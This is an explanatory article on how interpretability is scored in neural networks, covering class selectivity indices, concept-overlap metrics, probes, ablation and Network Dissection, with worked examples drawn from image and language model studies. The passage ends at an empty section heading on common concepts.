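# Measuring Interpretability with Selectivity, Alignment and Probe Scores

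## What interpretability scores measure

Interpretability scores are meant to measure how well a person can understand the inside of a trained neural network. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ordinary training doesn't tie any one of these numbers to a meaning. Researchers look for meanings afterwards and need a way to tell sound findings from wishful ones, but they have not agreed on one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize incompatible metrics, hand-picked examples and missing baselines. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought 19 earlier methods into one framework and compared 18 metrics just for judging short descriptions of single neurons.

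### The parts that get scored

The simplest part to score is a neuron, which yields one number per input, called its activation. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a small detector slides across the whole picture and produces a map of numbers called a channel. Researchers either average the map into one number per image or score it location by location. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations 2 and 1, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has activation 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Neurons, channels and directions are all units, meaning any part of a network that yields one number per input.

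Single neurons are often hard to describe neatly because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they synthesised images to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions share neurons. This works tolerably if few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated things without it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give a toy case with one on-off neuron and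 four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model must guess among three words the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds, even without superposition.

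Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units than neurons. An SAE is a second, small model that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction learned by the SAE, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present in this input. In the basic version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, so most of the f values are zero for any given input. Each learned feature, with its direction and its activation f, is called a latent, though many papers just call it a feature. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They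 concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents and found the latents easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether the model is really built out of such features or whether the features are a convenient description. A latent's score describes a unit in the SAE, and it applies to the original network only as far as the SAE reproduces what the network does.

### Four questions

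"How interpretable is this network?" runs together several questions, which different families of scores address.

| Question | Family of scores |
|---|---|
| Does a unit respond to one kind of input? | Selectivity indices |
| Does a unit match a concept that people can name? | Overlap scores, scores for written explanations |
| Can someone read a concept out of the whole layer? | Probe accuracy, with its controls |
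| Does the network use the unit or the information? | Ablation and other interventions |

A concept here is a property that people can name and label in data, such as "dog", "striped" or "noun". This limits what a concept match can reveal. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential attempt to label the channels of image networks automatically, points out that a unit may track something understandable and still score badly if the labelled dataset lacks that concept.

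A layer can encode a concept even when no single unit matches it. The standard tool for detecting this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from all the layer's activations together. An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that a layer can become much harder to interpret unit by unit without losing information. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a place-recognition network, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, because a following layer can undo it and produce the same outputs as before, and a linear probe can absorb it into its weights.

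The word "selectivity" has two unrelated meanings. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a unit's selectivity is how much more it responds to the class that excites it most than to the other classes on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a task with random but consistent labels, which it can only memorise. A layer of highly selective units may give a probe with low selectivity, or the reverse. The full terms "class selectivity" and "probe selectivity" are therefore safer.

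### Comparing two lists

Most scores for a single unit compare its activations with a concept's labels over the same inputs. The labels are usually 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. Oikarinen and colleagues show that methods which look very different, from crowdworkers judging images to a language model guessing activations, fit this pattern. The scores differ in the formula, the source of the labels, the choice of inputs (the probing dataset), and whether an input is a whole image, a pixel or a single word.

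Several common formulas also classify each unit as either active or inactive, so they need an activation threshold. Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each channel so that only the top 0.5% of its activations count as active. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) counts an SAE latent as active whenever its activation is above zero, a natural choice because SAE latents are usually zero.

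Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 inputs. The concept is present in 20 of them, the unit is active on 10, and 8 inputs have both. So 2 inputs have only the active unit, 12 have only the concept, and 978 have neither.

| Score | What it measures | This unit | A unit that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept | 8/10 = 0.80 | undefined |
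| Recall | Share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 16/30 = 0.53 | 0 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Inputs with both, divided by inputs with at least one | 8/22 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs on which unit and label agree | 986/1,000 = 98.6% | 98.0% |

The accuracy row is misleading. A dead unit scores 98.0% because the concept is absent from nearly all inputs, and a unit that never activates is correct on all of those. If a lower threshold makes the unit being scored count as active on 40 inputs, 16 of them with the concept, it catches four-fifths of the cases, but its accuracy is 97.2%, which is lower than the dead unit's.

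The same change swaps precision and recall, to 0.40 and 0.80, but leaves F1 and IoU unchanged. Neither F1 nor IoU can therefore distinguish a unit that misses many cases from one that fires too often. Reporting both adds no information, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and they always rank units in the same order.

Two other scores can use the raw activations, so they don't require a threshold. Correlation measures how closely the activations and the concept labels rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting half. If the activations in the original example are all 0 or 1, the correlation is 0.56 and the AUC is 0.70.

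AUC shares some of accuracy's weakness on rare concepts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs contain a concept, and an on-off unit fires on all 20 and on 20 others. The unit is wrong half the time it fires, but its AUC is 0.99 because those 20 mistakes are only about 2% of the inputs without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics by deleting correct labels or adding false ones and checking whether the score fell. F1, IoU and correlation passed, while accuracy and AUC failed, mainly because of how they handle rare concepts. These failures matter a good deal for SAE latents, which training pushes to fire rarely.

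Precision and recall also swap meanings between papers. The table treats the unit as a detector that predicts the concept, as do Klotz and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use the presence of the concept to predict that the unit fires, which gives the example unit a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. They call the choice arbitrary and note that the literature contains both. F1, IoU, accuracy and correlation are the same either way, but AUC would change from 0.70 to 0.89 in the example. A reader who sees "high recall" in a paper on neurons has to check whether the concept labels or the unit's firings were taken as the truth.

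A high matching score does not prove that a unit encodes a concept, whichever formula is used. If every boat in the dataset floats on water, a unit that detects water will match "boat" very well. Klotz and colleagues raise this concern about their own matching scores and supplement them with pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute.

### Whether the network uses what it holds

All the scores in the worked example measure how the input affects the unit. They don't measure how the unit affects the output, which Oikarinen and colleagues set aside as a separate but equally important problem. To study that effect, researchers have to intervene in the network. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a part's activation, let the rest of the computation run, and see what changes in the output. The replacement may be zero, the part's average value, or a value from a different input,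 and the choice affects the result. Morcos and colleagues were surprised to find that setting a unit to its average did more damage than setting it to zero.

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether the part is sufficient, researchers overwrite everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. A small effect under ablation is hard to interpret because networks often have redundant pathways, so another part may do the same work. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing every ablation with the removal of an equal number of random components.

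A probe can perfectly recover a concept from a hidden unit that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network outputs only the second unit's value. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the hidden units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, but overwriting that unit with any number leaves the output at 9.

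Trained networks show the same gap, in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. They trained probes to read the count from the network's activations, and separately copied activations from one image's run into another's, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing shapes were over 90% accurate, but copying those patches' activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches were much less accurate, but copying a single shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model on an artificial task, but the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

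The separation is less complete in a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements inside Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer falsely. They ranked SAE latents by how well they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top 200 latents in each ranking had only 22 in common. Ablating shared latents flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating latents that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The larger effect of the shared latents is unsurprising, since the researchers picked them partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% result is more informative, because ablating the probe-only latents shifted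 the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared ones but had much less effect on the model's answers. That effect was still well above the random baseline, so the probe-only latents did have a weak influence on the answers.

A network does not necessarily rely on a unit that responds to one kind of input. When Morcos and colleagues ablated channels in image classifiers one at a time, removing a highly class-selective channel hurt performance no more than removing an unselective one.

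## Selectivity indices for single units

Morcos and colleagues found that selective channels matter no more than unselective ones, but this result depends on how one scores selectivity. They adapted their class selectivity index from neuroscience, where researchers have long recorded from single brain cells while an animal views different stimuli. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires 30 times a second when a bar moves right and 10 times a second when it moves left. Researchers commonly express this preference as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum, which here is 20/40 = 0.5. A cell with no preference gets 0, and a cell that fires for only one direction gets 1, however active it is overall. As precedents, Morcos and colleagues cite De Valois and colleagues (1982) on orientation and direction in the macaque visual cortex, Britten and colleagues (1992) on visual motion,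 and Freedman and Assad (2006) on learned visual categories.

### The formula and its weaknesses

An image classifier has many more than two conditions to compare. For each class, Morcos and colleagues took a unit's average activation over the test images of that class. They then compared the class with the highest average against all the others:

class selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

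Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average across the remaining classes. Their networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the index lies between 0 and 1.

A unit with an average activation of 10 for one class and 1 for every other class scores 9/11 = 0.82. A unit with score s responds (1 + s)/(1 − s) times as strongly to the class that activates it most as it does, on average, to the other classes. A score of 0.5 means three times as strongly, and 0.9 means 19 times.

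The index can mislead because it averages the remaining classes. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 classes, and a unit averages 10 for two of them and 0 for the other 998. The second class barely raises μ_rest, so the unit scores 0.998 although its activation does not distinguish the two classes. If the unit averages 10 for 500 classes and 0 for the other 500, it scores 0.33. In general, a unit that responds equally to k of N classes and not at all to the rest scores (N − k)/(N + k − 2). A unit that responds this way to 100 of 1,000 classes scores 0.82, as does a unit that averages 10 for one class and 1 for the rest, although the two behave quite differently. The score also depends on the number of classes in the dataset. A unit that responds equally to only two classes scores 0.998 if there are 1,000 classes but 0.80 if there are ten.

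A constant background activation also changes the index. If the activation of the unit with averages of 10 and 1 rises by 10 on every image, the averages become 20 and 11, and the index falls from 0.82 to 0.29 even though the gap between the classes is still 9.

Class averages also hide differences within a class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed a unit that responds to only one image out of 1,000. It scores a perfect 1, the same as a unit that responds strongly to all 100 images of one class and to nothing else. They also constructed a unit that is highly active for all images but slightly more active for one class. It scores 0.06, even though all its most activating images come from that class.

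Trained networks contain many units like the two-class example. Gale and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. In its last hidden layer, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's top class and 0.831 when recalculated for the second-ranked class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans.

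### Other measures of the same units

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) added a measure they call Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity. For each class, they calculate how far the distribution of the unit's activations on images of that class departs from its distribution over all images, and keep the largest value.

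Both measures are easiest to calculate if a unit is treated as either on or off. Amjad and colleagues counted a ReLU unit as on whenever its activation was above zero. The table applies their method to constructed units, assuming 1,000 equally common classes and the same activation for every image in a class.

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
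| 1 class at 10, the rest at 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 bits | 9.97 bits |
| 2 classes at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.998 | 0.02 bits | 8.97 bits |
| 100 classes at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.82 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 500 classes at 10, the rest at 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 1 class at 10, the rest at 1 | 0.82 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Mutual information ranks the units in the first four rows in the reverse order of the class selectivity index. An on-off unit is most informative when it splits the classes in half, whereas a perfect detector of one rare class is nearly always off and so gives little information on average. The unit in the last row gets zero only because it is always on. With a threshold of 5 instead of 0, it would get the same values as the unit in the first row.

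Another approach uses only the images that activate a unit most. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, took up to 100 such images per neuron, each with at least 70% of the neuron's maximum activation. They weighted each image by its activation and counted how many classes, M, were needed to cover a fixed share of the total weight. With N images, their index is (N − M)/(N − 1). Suppose 100 images activate a neuron equally, and 60 show ladybirds, 25 show one other kind of beetle, and 15 come from 15 other classes. If the required share is 80%, two classes are enough and the index is 98/99 ≈ 0.99.

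This index also gives high scores to neurons that respond to many classes, since a neuron that needs ten classes still scores 0.91. But it comes with a list of the classes, so a reader can see whether they are ten kinds of dog or ten unrelated things. It contains no information about weaker activations. Rafegas and colleagues found neurons selective for digital clocks as early as the second convolutional layer of their network. Units can also be selective for properties other than the labels the network was trained to predict, such as colour, for which Rafegas and colleagues also built an index.

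Gale and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters by scoring thousands of AlexNet's hidden units in several ways. One measure, which they called precision, was the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to a single class. This is precision at a very high threshold. In 2015 Zhou, Khosla and others had used a similar measure, with human raters in place of class labels, and had called units above 0.75 "object detectors". By this standard, one of the units Gale and colleagues scored was a Monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of its top 60 images were Monarchs. Its class selectivity index was 0.92. But the top 60 covered only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the dataset that the network classified correctly, and 72 Monarch images didn't activate the unit at all.

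A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets in more other images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised informedness, the share of Monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit's informedness was 0.82 out of a possible 1, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs. That figure is high partly because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the 721,536 images. Even a unit that caught every Monarch and just 1% of the other images would be wrong about 85% of the time it fired.

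A stricter measure, which needs no threshold, is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from any other class. The highest share for any hidden unit was 8%, again for Monarchs. Across units, the class selectivity index correlated poorly with both precision (0.38) and informedness (0.14). The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11, here calculated from its top 100 images.

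Gale and colleagues also tested channels that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors with Network Dissection. One of the best, in a network trained to recognise places, had an average activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for other images. Buses made up 53 of the 100 images that activated it most, although only 300 of the 100,000 test images were buses. Another supposed bus detector, in a different network, had no buses in its top 100. Some images counted as non-buses may contain a bus, since each ImageNet picture has only one class label. Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet and similar networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but they grant that the dispute is partly about how good a detector must be to count as one. Their data are compatible with the weaker claim that the Monarch unit responds to some feature that is much more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

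### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more to the network by comparing each unit's class selectivity index with the increase in the network's error after they set the unit to zero. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying networks by focusing on such units could be misleading.

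Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The overall change was small because a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half the units caused a loss of over 10 points on at least one class when removed, and one that responded to waterfalls caused a loss of 50 points on the waterfall class.

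Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on its worst-affected class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any removal, since some class will do badly by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a blend of units, and found smaller worst-class drops than for the actual units. They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

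Amjad and colleagues found a different problem with the original analysis, which pooled neurons from different layers. They trained small, fully connected networks on three image datasets and removed neurons cumulatively, in order of their scores. When they ranked all the neurons together, mutual information did not identify the important ones, much as Morcos and colleagues had reported. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the neurons with the highest mutual information or KL selectivity generally did the most damage.

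The relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance can reverse when layers are combined, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but across the whole network, more selective neurons seem to matter less. In the networks that Amjad and colleagues studied, later layers were generally more selective and also had more spare neurons.

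The paradox does not entirely invalidate the original result. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed each layer of their convolutional networks separately and did not find the positive relationship. One difference is that they normally trained those networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and also made individual channels less selective. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained this way.

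Redundancy is also a problem for both sides. If removing a unit has little effect, its information may be useless, or it may be important enough that other units carry it too. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found features that several units represented redundantly. In one layer of 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

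In the opposite case, synergy, single-unit scores can miss information that units carry jointly. For example, two on-off neurons might encode two equally common classes, with class A when exactly one neuron is on and class B otherwise. If each neuron is on half the time in both classes, each has zero mutual information with the class, although the two together determine it. Any score calculated one unit at a time would rate both neurons as uninformative.

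### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has another limit: it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. The damage doesn't reveal whether the network could have learned to do without selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this directly by changing what the network is trained to do. Because the class selectivity index is a smooth function of the activations, they could add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

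loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

The classification error is cross-entropy, and the second term is a regulariser. A negative α makes selectivity increase the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α makes training increase it. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective. For each setting they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. The architectures were two ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, and one similar to VGG16, an older convolutional design.

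| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20-fold | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | falls by 0.5 points |
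| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | falls by about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity hurt accuracy much more than reducing it did. Even the smallest increase Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%. They concluded that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and that ordinary training can produce more of it than is useful.

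The network might lower its measured selectivity by learning a rotation like the one Bau and colleagues applied. Each unit would then look unselective, but later layers could still read out the class-selective directions. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations and gives the same result if one set is rotated. If the regulariser merely rotated the activations, the distance between a regularised network and an ordinary one should match the distance between two regularised networks with different random starts. The first distance was significantly larger at every setting for ResNet20 and at every setting but the weakest for ResNet18.

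That check shows that the representation changed by more than a rotation, but not that the selectivity is gone. For a more direct check, they searched each layer for the rotation of the activations that maximised the class selectivity index, and treated the result as an upper bound on the selectivity hidden in other directions. They also shifted each direction to make its lowest activation zero, so that adding a constant background could not lower the index. The bound fell as the regulariser got stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Class-selective directions therefore remained just before the output, even though the individual units had become less selective.

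The experiment is strong evidence that a network can classify well without highly class-selective units, but much weaker evidence against studying units at all. A unit that detects fur or wheels responds to many classes, so it has a modest class selectivity index, but it may be easy to understand and useful. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with little orientation selectivity.

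### Early training and robustness

It is odd that networks keep learning class-selective units if they do not need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) traced these units to the beginning of training, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Average selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

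To test whether the early spike was useful, they applied a strong version of the selectivity regulariser (α = −20) to the early and middle layers. Networks regularised from the start performed significantly worse, but those regularised from any point after the first epoch did almost as well as networks trained without it. When they stopped regularising after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. At α = −1 the starting time made little difference, which fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild regularisation throughout training is harmless or even helpful.

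Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective units provide a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear, with layers that do little more than compute weighted sums. In this phase, the early and late layers had similar representations, so the late layers could have used class information from the early ones. The mechanism remains unknown. A penalty this strong may also disrupt the first epoch in ways unrelated to selectivity, and early training is known to be sensitive to other disturbances. Increasing selectivity during the early epochs did not help either.

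In the ablations, removing the most selective channels did more harm early in training than later. Throughout training, it did less harm than removing random channels in the early and middle layers, but more harm in the last group of layers.

Selectivity affects robustness as well as accuracy on clean test images. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used the same regulariser and tested the networks on altered images. Less selective networks were more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions, by up to 4 percentage points on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet. But they were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool the network. Their outputs also changed more in response to small changes in the input, which may explain the vulnerability. Whether ordinary training produces too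 much selectivity therefore depends on which kinds of altered input the network has to handle.

### From image classifiers to language models

These experiments show that some networks classify images well with little class selectivity in their units. This refutes the general claim that networks need selective units, regardless of how newer models behave, but it can't establish that such units are dispensable in every network. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional networks trained to classify images, and Ranadive and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to language.

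The index needs changes before researchers can apply it to language models. These models predict the next piece of text rather than choosing from a short list of classes like "dog" and "bus", so researchers have to choose categories themselves, such as topics or languages. Many language models also allow negative activations, for which the formula can give scores outside its intended range. A unit with averages of 2 and −1 would score 3/1 = 3, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

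Recent studies have used several substitutes. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) takes the absolute values of a neuron's activations, subtracts their average on distractor prompts from their average on prompts from a target task, and divides the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. This score has no upper limit, and a negative value marks a neuron as a candidate for removal. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a unit's activation and uses average precision, which is higher when sentences with the concept rank near the top. If there are two such sentences and they rank first and third, the score is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Negative activations and constant backgrounds don't distort this score because it depends only on the order of the sentences.

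Neurons that respond to one human language are a popular test case. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses language activation probability entropy, a measure that Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced. The measure takes the share of each language's text on which a neuron is active, rescales these shares to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, which is low if one language dominates. With seven languages, a neuron active on 30% of Chinese text and 1% of text in each of the others has an entropy of 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.95. If it is also active on 30% of Japanese text, its entropy rises to 1.03, and it looks less language-specific.

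This penalty for sharing can give a misleading picture of a whole model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) allowed neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to belong to a group of two or three languages. It classified 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese as shared with other languages, and Chinese and Japanese alone shared 57.6%. Three methods for finding neurons specific to one language had missed the Chinese neurons. The class selectivity index has the opposite fault when there are many classes, because it gives a unit that responds to two of them a nearly perfect score. Neither score shows how many categories a unit responds to.

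Selectivity also changes with model size, but not in the same way for all neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models and looked for neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation. These "Rosetta neurons" became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Rosetta neurons also made up a smaller share of larger models, since a model with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. An average over all neurons could therefore hide a small population that becomes more selective. The study did not measure selectivity with the class selectivity index, so its values are not comparable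 with those from the image classifiers.

Evidence on whether language models depend on their selective neurons is mixed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 language models and removed the highest-ranked ones. It scored each neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to that neuron. Removing the Chinese neurons had a significantly selective effect on Chinese in all 17 models. For English, the selective effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them. Which language appeared localised, and how cleanly, varied with the method used to score importance. The only conclusion consistent across scoring methods was that most models contain some language-specific structure.

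## Overlap between units and labelled concepts

Selectivity scores for image classifiers usually compare a unit's activations across whole images sorted by class, so they don't show whether a unit that is more active for bedrooms responds to the bed, the lamp or the wallpaper. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the places in an image where a channel is most active with the places where a labelled concept appears.

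### How Network Dissection works

The method needs images with labels for what appears where. Bau and colleagues built such a collection by merging five existing datasets, and called it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each concept defines a segmentation task, which is to mark exactly the pixels where the concept appears, and Bau and colleagues graded every channel on all 1,197 tasks. The procedure for each channel is as follows:

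1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at each location.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. It is the same for every image, so a channel can be active across much of one picture and nowhere in the next.
3. Enlarge the activation maps to the size of the labelled images. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, a map has 14 × 14 locations for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Interpolation fills in the values between locations.
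4. Mark every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels are the channel's mask.
5. For each concept, calculate the IoU of the mask and the concept, counting pixels across the whole dataset.
6. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The five source datasets label different things, so step 5 leaves out images that have no label in the concept's category. An image without material labels therefore can't count against a channel that responds to wood.

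Suppose the scored images contain 1,000,000 pixels. A channel's mask covers 5,000 of them, the label "bus" covers 20,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 3,000/22,000 = 0.14, well above the cut-off, although the mask misses 85% of the bus pixels and 40% of the mask lies outside any bus. Because pixels are counted over the whole dataset, large objects affect the IoU more than small ones. One close-up bus of 10,000 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant buses of 100 pixels each.

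To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

### Alignment rates

An alignment rate expresses the same results as a share, either of the units that match at least one concept above a stated cut-off or of the concepts that at least one unit matches. Suppose a layer has ten units and the list has 30 concepts. Six units pass the cut-off, three for "dog", two for "sky" and one for "wheel". The layer has three unique detectors, and its alignment rate is 60% for units but 10% for concepts. If a higher cut-off leaves only two of the dog units, the rates drop to 20% and about 3%.

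The concept list matters as much as the cut-off. Adding concepts can never lower the share of units that pass, since each unit keeps its best match, but it can easily lower the share of concepts matched. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a later version of the method, with a list of 335 kinds of object and 1,452 object parts. The part list was long mainly because it included the top, bottom, left and right half of every object. With the same cut-off for objects and parts, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 matched 51 of the objects and 22 of the parts, giving a concept alignment rate of 15% for objects and 1.5% for parts.

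Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The ranking does depend on whether one counts unique detectors in total or per unit. In a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found the most unique detectors in ResNet but the most per unit in VGG. They acknowledge that the total may favour large networks.

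A unit's label also depends on the images used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a place-recognition network twice, using a different dataset from Broden each time. Sixty units received very different labels. One matched "pool table" in the first dataset with an IoU of 0.069 and "horse" in the second with 0.171. The label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 in the other, which suggests that most of these units don't respond to both concepts. The two datasets differ a lot in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to its training data.

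### A limit on common concepts

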